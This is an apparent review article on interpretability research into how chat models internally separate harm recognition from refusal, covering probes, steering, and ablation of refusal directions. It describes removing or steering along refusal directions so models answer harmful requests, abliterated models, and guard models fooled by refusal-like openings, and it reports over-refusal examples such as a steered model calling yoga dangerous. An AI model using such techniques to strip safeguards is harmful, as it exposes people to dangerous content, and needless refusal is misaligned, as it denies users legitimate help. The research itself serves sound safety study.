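# Internal features that distinguish refusal, compliance and harmful fulfilment in chat models

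## Refusal, compliance and harmful fulfilment, and how to look for them inside a model

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most developers also train the model to refuse some requests, so that it will provide a soup recipe but won't help with a fraud. Even after this training, chat models sometimes supply dangerous content, and they sometimes refuse an innocent question because it contains an alarming word.

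Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally, including what differs inside a model between refusal, compliance and harmful fulfilment. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can recover facts about the request and the coming reply. These facts can help answer questions that the reply alone leaves open. If a model answers a harmful request, researchers can ask whether its activations represented the harm. If it refuses, they can ask whether the reason was harm, missing information, or that the task ranks low among those the model picks when it has a choice. This work requires access to activations, so researchers outside the large companies mostly use models with published weights, often with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

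### Four outcomes

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, whatever the reason, and compliance is a response that does it. Either can be right or wrong depending on the request, which gives four groups:

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | harmful-refused | harmful-complied |
| **Benign request** | benign-refused (over-refusal) | benign-complied |

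Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort prompts this way by how the unmodified model responds, then test their interventions on 200 prompts, 50 from each group. The balance matters because a model that refused everything would look perfect if tested only on harmful prompts.

The table does not record whether the response itself contains anything harmful. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A correct answer is harmless, and so is a reply that refuses to explain acts of violence. A harm label on the response would be the same for both, so refusal needs its own label. A reply can also comply with a harmful request and still contain nothing harmful. Harmful fulfilment is therefore narrower than harmful-complied, because the reply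 must both comply with a harmful request and supply the harmful content.

### Replies that fit badly

Partial compliance is the obvious trouble, and researchers do not even use the words in the same way. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, arrange responses on a scale: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance, full compliance. Their partial compliance is a vague, general answer with no actionable detail and no refusal phrase, and they count it as a kind of refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, mean by the same term a reply that delivers a recognisable part of what the user requested, and they keep it apart from refusal. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found 17% full compliance, 4% partial compliance and 77% non-compliance. In about three quarters of the few remaining cases,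 a filter on the provider's side blocked the request and the model returned no text. (Such a block is a refusal from the user's point of view, but it need not reflect anything in the model's activations.)

Some replies say one thing and do another. Li and colleagues classify these by what they do and ignore what they say, which is surely right but does not settle every case. In one of their examples, a user asks Zephyr, a small open model, for malware code. Zephyr claims that it cannot write code, then outlines the steps a malicious developer would take. Li and colleagues label this reply as non-compliance with an alternative attached, since the user wanted code and got none. A judge who asked whether the reply contained harmful material might well label it harmful fulfilment.

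A third kind of misfit is an answer too poor to do harm, because it is incoherent or its instructions are wrong or empty. Because such answers are common after an experimenter alters a model's activations, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) scores every output both for refusal and for harmful content. A drop in refusals alone would not show that the model had begun to provide harmful content.

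The four groups also don't distinguish refusals by their reason. Joad and colleagues define the harmful side of their scheme as prompts that the model should refuse, but some of these prompts are harmless, such as requests with essential information missing, requests to transcribe audio the model cannot hear, and questions that assume the model has a body. A refusal is safety-motivated if the model refuses because it treats the request as harmful. The explanation in the reply is weak evidence of that, since stated reasons can be implausible, as with Zephyr's claim that it could not write code. Of the refusals Li and colleagues collected, 70% cited ethics or harm, 6% policy and 1% incapacity, while 23% gave no reason.

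### Labelling the responses

Experiments on activations involve hundreds or thousands of replies, which a person or a program has to label. The method that takes the least work is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues search each reply for twelve phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a match anywhere in the text as a refusal. They also calculate a refusal score that doesn't require a reply. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that usually begin its refusals, and take the log-odds of the total P, log(P / (1 − P)).

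Phrase matching detects refusals less accurately than a trained classifier does. Rao and colleagues tested detectors on replies to XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe questions mixed with innocent ones that resemble them. They report F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. A keyword list scored 71.0, their own trained classifier WildGuard 92.8, and GPT-4 with a suitable prompt 98.1. Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, scored 64.1 when they counted every "safe" verdict as a refusal, so harm detection is no substitute for refusal detection. Joad and colleagues found a smaller gap on their own set of XSTest replies, where phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time and WildGuard 96.3%. Those percentages cover only the replies on which all three annotators agreed. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time.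 The hard cases include a reply in which the model says it can't give specific pest control advice and then offers general information about bed bugs.

Caveats are a persistent source of classification error. Rao and colleagues examined the mistakes of an early version of their classifier and found that most of the difficult categories were compliant answers with warnings or qualifications, so they wrote extra training examples to cover them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests a related weakness in guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for harm. In its experiments, inserting a refusal-like cue at the start of a harmful reply often flips the guard's harm label to unharmful but leaves its refusal label unchanged. A reply that opens with a disclaimer and then delivers the harmful content can therefore be labelled as harmless compliance.

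Large general-purpose models can also act as judges. GPT-5.5, using Li and colleagues' codebook, agreed with the human label on 95 of 100 replies when choosing between full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. But judges can refuse too. Claude Opus 4.8 produced no usable label for five of the same 100 cases because its provider's filter intervened. All five concerned malware, weapons or mass violence, so the missing labels cluster among the worst requests.

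Human labels are the standard for all of this, but annotators agree less about harm than about refusal. In the WildGuard project, three annotators labelled each item. Their Fleiss kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.72 on whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was harmful. Li and colleagues report perfect agreement on their compliance categories, but their two coders were authors who had refined the codebook together over three pilot rounds.

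Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0 to 4%. Other developers' models do not fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 apologised in none of its refusals, Grok 4.20 in 25% and Qwen3-32B in 61%. A detector that relied on apologies would catch nearly every refusal by GPT-4o and almost none by GPT-5.3, so it would falsely show a steep drop in refusals between the two.

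The twelve-phrase list holds up better than that because half of its phrases state an inability, such as "I can't", and these remain common. But the newest models also write things like "I won't write that", which the list doesn't catch. It also misses the opening of a Claude Opus 4.6 refusal that Li and colleagues quote, "I'm not going to help with this". How much the list misses now depends on how often a given model uses "won't" instead of "can't", so researchers have to check each model.

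### Reading and changing activations

Chat models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. A token's activation can draw only on the text up to that point, so the last token of the request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. The last token of the template comes immediately before the reply. Researchers tend to look for recognition of harm at the end of the request and for a coming refusal at the end of the template.

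For each token the model keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, information that an early layer adds can persist until a later layer uses it.

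A direction is a vector r in this space, scaled to length one for convenience. The projection of x onto r is the dot product x·r, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Researchers read this number as the strength of a feature. It has no natural unit, so *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for instance, expresses projections in standard deviations of a pool of 10,000 benign prompts.

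The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher averages the activations of two sets of prompts at a chosen layer and token, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the result by its length. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions; Joad and colleagues used 32 of each. Another method is to train a probe, usually a linear formula w·x + b, where x is the activation. The researcher fits the weights w and constant b to labelled examples, then tests the probe on held-out examples. The label can be a category such as "harmful" or a number such as a utility, which summarises how strongly a model favours a task when it chooses between options. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary, supply candidate directions without labels.

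Two operations change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

Since r·r = 1, the new projection is x·r + α, so steering raises the reading by exactly α and leaves everything perpendicular to r alone. Ablation removes the component along r:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

After ablation, the projection onto r is x·r − x·r = 0 for every prompt, harmful or benign.

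### What the usual contrast mixes together

Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful instructions with harmless ones. Their models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and typically answered the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. In a talk on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues ask whether separate clusters for these two groups in activation space reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mix.

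Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose the mean projections onto some direction are as follows (the figures come from no experiment):

| Invented mean scores | Refused | Complied | Refused minus complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Benign** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Harmful minus benign** | 3 | 3 | |

The usual contrast, harmful-refused minus benign-complied, gives 6 − 1 = 5. This overstates the refusal effect, because 3 of the 5 comes from the harm and only 2 from the refusal. The two group means alone can't show this split, since a direction that tracked only harm or only refusal could also give 5. Separating the two effects requires comparisons that hold one factor fixed. Harmful-refused minus harmful-complied, or benign-refused minus benign-complied, isolates the refusal effect. Harmful-refused minus benign-refused, or harmful-complied minus benign-complied,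 isolates the harm effect.

More data of the usual kind does not make the direction less of a mixture, because the direction barely changes as data is added. Joad and colleagues found that directions from random sets of 32 harmful-refused and 32 benign-complied prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from a pool of nearly 20,000. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

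The same experiments show that real activations are less regular than the invented table, where refusal adds 2 whether or not the request is harmful. If refusal added the same vector in both rows, harmful-refused minus harmful-complied would point the same way as benign-refused minus benign-complied, but their cosine similarity was about 0.28. The usual contrast was almost perpendicular to the benign pair, at about 0.10, and Joad and colleagues conclude that it tracks whether a request is harmful or benign rather than refusal in general. However, over-refusals are scarce. Their XSTest set had 161 harmful-refused and 194 benign-complied examples but only 32 in each of the other two groups, and directions computed from benign refusals in different datasets were barely aligned (about 0.15). Some of the apparent difference between refusing harmful and benign requests may therefore be noise or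 a difference between datasets.

The confounded contrast is so popular because nearly all of a well-trained model's responses fall into two of the four groups, leaving few examples in the others. This scarcity also means that the prompts in the rare groups are unusual. A harmful request that gets an answer is often borderline or veiled, so comparing requests with the same harm label does not control for their other differences. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports Karne's finding that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which triggers both the monitor and the refusal. In the invented table, explicitness alone could account for the 2-point difference between the harmful-refused and harmful-complied groups.

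Wording can change how a model responds to a request. In an example from Joad and colleagues, a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene drew a refusal on safety grounds, but a version with the same structure and no explicit mention of crime drew a request for clarification. Matching requests on meaning, topic and bluntness as well as on the harm label is laborious, but without it a researcher can only say that refused and answered requests differ inside the model, not that the difference is related to refusing.

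### Decodable, effective, used

If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful, on prompts it has never seen, then that information is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can extract it. Later layers may not extract it, though. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, including its topic and style, and a probe can detect information that plays no part in the reply.

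Steering and ablation can show that a direction has a causal effect on what the model does. This is stronger evidence, but it needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harm direction at first seemed to reverse 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's judgements. It reversed none in a repeat that matched the size of the push and included random directions for comparison. The paper's causal claim now rests on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, where 33% of judgements flipped. Even a well-controlled effect leaves harm and refusal confounded when a direction mixes the two, because either part can induce refusals.

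Whether the model actually uses the feature on ordinary prompts is a further question. Arditi and colleagues steer by adding the whole difference between the two means, which in the invented table would carry a benign request from 1 all the way to 6. That the model then refuses shows what it does when the reading changes by 5, and says little about whether a natural difference of 2 decides between refusing and answering a harmful request. A more direct test would take two closely matched harmful requests, one refused and one answered, and give the answered one the other's projection s, leaving the rest of its activation alone:

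x′ = x + (s − x·r)r

If the swap turns the reply into a refusal, and the reverse swap turns the refusal into an answer, then the natural variation along r causally affects whether the model refuses. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions test whether directions are relevant but don't establish that those directions ordinarily mediate refusal.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) considers a model that fails to refuse harmful requests when they are encoded. Either the encoding has degraded the model's representation of harm, or the representation is intact and the later layers fail to act on it. The first problem would call for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to how the later layers read the representation. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, and the paper's attempt to tell them apart with a probe did not hold up well enough to count as a finding.

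## What activations reveal: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Between the end of a request and the start of the reply come a few template tokens, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that they matter. When the researchers left them out, models refused harmful instructions far less often, although the instructions had not changed. If refusal takes shape at these tokens, the last token of the request might carry information about harm but little about refusal. (To say that a model recognises harm, in this work, means only that harm is decodable from its activations.)

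### Two places to read

Zhao and colleagues tested this on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They used plain instructions, with no disguise or role-play, and sorted them into the four groups. In the activations of each layer, the harmful-refused instructions form one cluster and the benign-complied instructions another. To see where the two misbehaving groups fall, they compared each activation h with both clusters:

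s = cos(h, harmful-refused cluster) − cos(h, benign-complied cluster)

Here cos is cosine similarity, so a positive s puts the instruction nearer the harmful-refused cluster. The two positions gave opposite results:

| | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful-complied** | nearer harmful-refused | nearer benign-complied |
| **Benign-refused** | nearer benign-complied | nearer harmful-refused |

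At the end of the request, the activations group by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the chat template, they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. So even when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, its activations at the end of the request usually reflect whether the request is actually harmful.

The harm reading depends on the exact token position. Zhao and colleagues also tried every template token after the request and three tokens before those. When averaged over the middle layers, both misbehaving groups fell on the side matching their harm label in all three models only at the last token of the request.

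They raise an objection to their own reading of the second column. The activations at the end of the template might still group by harm, and the model might have misclassified these requests. It would then answer a harmful request because it represented that request as harmless, and the clusters would look the same. Clustering can't distinguish between these explanations, so they turned to an intervention.

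### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the request. The refusal direction comes from the last token of the template. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. That is low, but higher than expected by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical for a model of seven or eight billion parameters, the cosine similarities between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

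Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. The reply-inversion test therefore adds a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct reply to a harmful request, which the model would normally refuse, is now a word of acceptance.

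For a request to make a cake, the unaltered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it unchanged. For a request to make a bomb, the unaltered model answers "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal.

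The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good. If the harmfulness direction were just a refusal direction, adding it should have produced "No", but it produced the opposite answer. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request also gave "No", which, taken literally, means that the model now judged the request harmless. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "No" being itself a word of refusal, which seems right. But a push towards refusal words would also produce "No" for the cake request, whatever the model's judgement, so that answer can't show that the judgement stayed the same.

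The harmfulness direction also varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does, so privacy violations and violence, for example, may produce different readings. Maruyama and Pace, whose work on training is discussed below, found something similar in another model. The directions for seven kinds of harm overlapped but remained distinct, and the privacy direction was the furthest from the rest.

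### Harm early, refusal late

Later work has looked for the same separation across layers. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each paired with its base model, which has learned only to predict text. At each layer, they trained one harm probe on the update that attention adds and another on the MLP's update. In all 36 models, the attention probes detected harm better on average over the layers, with the largest gap in early layers.

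Their measure of refusal needs no probe. They feed a residual-stream vector h straight to the model's output stage, as if no layers remained, and compare the scores z that it gives to words of refusal and words of compliance:

R(h) = log Σ exp(z_refusal) − log Σ exp(z_compliance)

The change in R across an update is how much refusal the update adds. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones leaves the part that responds to harm.

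By this measure, MLPs do most of the writing in chat models, and they do it in late layers. The last quarter of the network accounted for a median of 23% of positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in chat models, and net MLP writing rose from base to chat in all 18 pairs. The harm probes, however, showed no systematic improvement. The extra training seems to have taught these models to refuse, using a distinction between harmful and harmless text that they had already learned. Weng and colleagues read base models at the end of the plain input but chat models at the end of the template, which could have affected the comparison. When they repeated it on six pairs with the same input and position, the increase in writing persisted, though its spread across layers varied.

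In six models that write out their reasoning first, refusal writing stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped just before the visible answer.

Other studies find the same order. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at the last input token separates harmful from harmless prompts well by layer 16, yet changing one later layer decision can still reverse the outcome. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the shift in the residual stream when a multilingual model refuses grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeds 0.10. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that their overall structure recurs in five model families.

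*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also locates the refusal decision at the template tokens, in four architectures. Activations at these tokens vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. The refusal direction there had no detectable link with a direction for moral judgements. A moderate link could go unnoticed, though, because unrelated directions in so small a space can have quite large cosines by chance (up to about 0.41 in one of the models).

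### Recognition and execution axes

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, build the two directions in another way. They compare the ordinary model with a masked version, in which they switch off the attention heads (parallel units within attention) that contribute most to refusal. Write H and B for the activations on harmful and benign prompts in the ordinary model, and H₀ and B₀ for those in the masked one. The two axes are then approximately

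recognition = H₀ − B₀

execution = (H − H₀) − (B − B₀)

The recognition axis captures how activations differ between harmful and benign prompts when the refusal heads are inactive. The execution axis is what those heads add on harmful prompts, minus what they add regardless of the prompt.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the axes are nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and in deep layers their cosine falls to about what random vectors give. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an early reflex that later comes apart. The deep-layer result fits the other studies, but the early opposition may owe something to the arithmetic. Rearranging the second formula gives

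execution = (H − B) − (H₀ − B₀)

which contains the recognition axis with a minus sign. Noise in H₀ − B₀ therefore pushes the two axes into opposition, and so does any increase in that contrast that comes from the masking itself.

Wu and colleagues tested the execution axis by adding it to the activations on harmless prompts that none of the models had refused. On 100 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, Llama then refused 96%, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. On a second harmless set, the figures were 64%, 6% and 28%. They call the axis a functional switch for refusal, which fits the Llama results but overstates the effect on Mistral and Qwen.

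One test of the recognition axis used 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about the best way to make someone sleep. Adding the axis raised the share of prompts that the model interpreted as harmful from 4% to 42% in Llama, from 27% to 74% in Mistral and from 8% to 96% in Qwen. When Llama interpreted a prompt as harmful, it refused only about a tenth of the time and usually wrote something dark with a warning. Mistral and Qwen refused more than nine times in ten. Later layers can therefore turn recognition into refusal even when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, but how reliably they do so differs between models.

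### Harm directions in models that no longer refuse

If harm and refusal are separate, a model that no longer refuses should still recognise harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on 12 small models, made up of a base, a chat and an "abliterated" version from each of four families. An abliterated model is a chat model whose refusal direction has been removed from its weights. He compared six ways to obtain a harm direction, three of which learn from 100 harmful and 100 benign labelled prompts.

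The main score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The second column below gives the share of harmful prompts that the method catches when false alarms are limited to 1% of benign prompts.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 80% |
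| Difference in means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Angle to an optimised direction | 0.962 | 61% |
| Three methods without harm labels | below 0.78 | below 5% |

The abliterated models matched their chat counterparts to within 0.003 AUROC, so removing refusal barely changed how well harm could be read from their activations. Zhao and colleagues found much the same after fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions. The base models also scored about as well, in line with Weng and colleagues' result.

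A direction from a base model usually still worked on its chat version, and in three families AUROC fell by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3, however, the chat model's direction lay 73° from the base model's. On the chat model, the base direction's AUROC fell by 0.057 and its catch rate fell from 75% to 18%. A newly fitted direction worked well, so the chat model still held the information, but along a different direction.

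Llorente-Saguer's main method takes the largest value of each activation entry across all the prompt's tokens, while Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction from the last template token alone. Applied to the same chat-formatted prompts at the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart, and removing the second direction barely affected harm detection with the first. Both directions separated harmful from benign prompts very well, but this contrast mixes harm with refusal, so the scores can't show which direction tracks refusal. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how the researcher collects the activations, and is not necessarily the feature the model uses.

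### Telltale words

High scores like these can arise simply because harmful and harmless datasets use different words. Maruyama and Pace found evidence of this in Olmo 3 7B, an open model. At each of 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they computed directions from seven kinds of harmful prompt and from harmless Alpaca prompts. AUROC was already very high near initialisation, when the model's weights were close to random and it had learned almost nothing.

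An untrained model can't represent harm, but it gives each token its own random vector, which the residual stream carries forward. If a word or even a full stop is common in one dataset and rare in the other, a linear formula can use it to tell them apart. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular harmful set, ended in a punctuation mark, while almost none in Alpaca did. Final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so he stripped it from all prompts before fitting anything.

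Researchers have three main remedies, and each leaves a gap that another can partly fill.

A **text-only baseline** measures how well a classifier can detect harmful prompts without using the model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short runs of words, on the same data as their probes. The probes were more than 98% accurate. The naive Bayes classifier's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and usually exceeded 95%, so a probe's near-perfect score on those datasets was little evidence that the model had recognised harm. The baseline needs to be simple for this comparison to be informative, because a large text classifier may also recognise harm, and matching its accuracy would not show that a probe relied on wording.

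**Matched prompts** keep the form of a request but change whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts this way, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless sets classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. Paraphrasing the rewritten prompts, while keeping their content harmless, raised the figure to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words.

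Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that probes capture shallow patterns instead of harm. That is fair for the probes they trained, but their training data contained hardly any harmless requests in the suspicious form, so training didn't discourage the probes from relying on that form. The failure doesn't show that the models lack a better representation. Training on matched pairs would be a stronger test, ideally with XSTest-style questions added, because a probe could still tell the bomb request from the bread request by a telltale word.

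Maruyama and Pace got more encouraging results with better controls. When they reworded the test prompts, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, though it stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. On Wang and colleagues' matched prompts, the randomly initialised model scored close to chance, and the score rose more or less steadily during training. A word list would not produce that rise, so the model must learn some of the harm signal. But when Maruyama and Pace used the paraphrased harmless prompts, whose sentence structure no longer matched the harmful ones, high scores reappeared early in training.

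**Transfer to new datasets** is the third remedy, but the studies appear to disagree about it. Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on two held-out harmful sets. Wang and colleagues' probes correctly labelled at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of those two sets, and in one case none. The choice of metric may explain part of the difference. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share of them that score above a threshold chosen on other data. If harmful prompts from a new source score lower than the old ones but still higher than benign prompts, accuracy falls sharply while AUROC barely changes. The two studies also read different layers and tokens. A high AUROC on new data therefore supports a general harm direction, but it doesn't show that a probe with a fixed threshold would be reliable in use.

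### Telling the four groups apart

Activations easily separate harmful prompts that the model refuses from benign prompts that it complies with, but wording alone separates them nearly as well, so the other comparisons are more informative.

Among the prompts a model refuses, activations at the end of the request tend to reflect whether the prompt is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for refused harmless prompts lay nearer the harmless cluster. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines refused harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Its harmless prompts were tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". A probe separated them from the refused harmful prompts almost perfectly from the first layer. This is suspiciously early, and Maskey and colleagues say the probe may have picked up surface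 differences between the datasets.

They subtracted the mean of answered benign prompts from the mean of each refused group, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. Some of that similarity arises because both directions subtract the same mean. Over-refused prompts also stayed close to answered prompts for the same task (over-refused translation requests were near answered ones, for example), and the direction from answered to refused differed between tasks. Measuring activations along a single refusal direction may therefore miss many over-refusals.

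Weng and colleagues found higher harm readings for harmless prompts that their models refused than for those they answered. This finding and that of Zhao and colleagues can both be true. In the previous section's invented table, benign-refused prompts score 3, which is three times the benign-complied score of 1 but still closer to it than to the harmful-refused score of 6. Some over-refusals may therefore begin with a mild false alarm about harm, even if most of the refusal arises later.

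Activations at the end of the request also distinguish harmful prompts that the model answers from benign ones that it answers, at least on average and for plainly worded prompts. It is harder to tell from activations whether the model will refuse a given harmful request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) held harm fixed and found that a direction for the decision to refuse or comply was almost unrelated to the harm direction (cosine 0.06). The decision direction predicted the outcome only weakly, ranking a refused request above an answered one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

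Two readings, one at each position, can therefore place many prompts in the right group, with much more confidence about harm than about refusal. They can't identify harmful fulfilment, because before the reply begins they can show only that a request is harmful and that the model is about to answer it. They can't show whether the answer will contain dangerous instructions or be vague or useless.

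## What happens when a refusal direction is added or removed

Most experiments that change a model's activations to see whether it still refuses repeat or revise one by Arditi and colleagues.

### One direction in thirteen models

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the request. Each difference was a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on a small validation set and kept the one that best induced refusal when added and prevented it when ablated, while otherwise changing the model little.

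Researchers tested the refusal direction on new prompts. When they added it to the models' activations, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". When they removed it, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions and produced unsafe content instead. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so general damage to the models does not explain the drop in refusals.

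Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient for refusal, in that adding it is enough to make the model refuse, and necessary, in that the model rarely refuses harmful requests without it. Both claims can be true even if other directions would also work, and neither establishes what the direction represents. In the yoga reply, the model invents a danger, as one would expect if the direction represented harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning, and they present their result as an existence proof.

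Later work has largely confirmed that one direction can control safety refusals, but has found evidence against the suggestion that there is only one such direction.

### Several directions do the same job

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. It finds cones, which are sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal on their own and in any combination with no negative weights. Tests on 256 vectors sampled from each cone confirmed cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

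Even when a cone contains many directions that control refusal, an experimenter may need only one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions beyond which adding or ablating further ones gives little extra control. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, that number was one. Three extraction methods produced different directions, which controlled refusal about equally well.

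The results were very different when a system instruction told the model to decline every request, so that it would refuse even to explain nuclear fission. Five directions together still did not reliably control these refusals. Refusing on instruction is a form of instruction-following, so it may depend on much of what the model uses to follow instructions in general. Replies that begin with "I cannot" may therefore not all come from the same mechanism.

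### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues made the broadest comparison of naturally occurring refusals. They computed 11 directions, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones. Six directions come from safety and policy topics, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two come from requests that exceed the model's abilities or assume it has a human life, and two from requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer. The last, from XSTest, is labelled "over-refusal" but contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones, so it provides little evidence about how models refuse harmless requests.

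In Gemma-2-9B, refusal directions for different kinds of prompt typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest is −0.06, between the XSTest and incomplete-request directions, and the highest is 0.92, between the hate speech and crime directions. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because directions from different samples of the same kind of prompt have similarities above 0.95. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for inability and missing information.

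Ten of the directions are calculated by subtracting activations on the same pool of benign prompts, which makes them look more alike than they otherwise would. Directions could also look further apart if the prompts for different kinds of refusal differ in topic. Joad and colleagues checked this by labelling every prompt with one of 18 topics. Each kind of refusal covered many topics, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the distances.

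They then steered three models along each direction and counted refusals on the balanced set of 200 prompts, where the unaltered model should refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. At the reported strengths, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Most of the directions did the same to Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The clearest exception was the incomplete-request direction, which raised Llama's refusal rates only to 65% and 70% and left Qwen's essentially unchanged at 50% and 47%.

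Steering therefore did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. It made them refuse both. But when nearly every reply is a refusal, any two directions will look the same, and the differences are easier to see at moderate strength. In Gemma, one such setting of the professional-advice direction gave 98% refusal on harmful prompts and 82% on benign ones. At the same strength, the direction from questions that assume a human life gave 95% and 38%. The inability and missing-information directions generally needed a stronger push to reach the same over-refusal rate. (How far any of them raised refusal above its starting point is less certain. At the weakest setting, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of benign prompts, well below the 50% at which the test set is supposed to start.)

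### The reason a steered model gives

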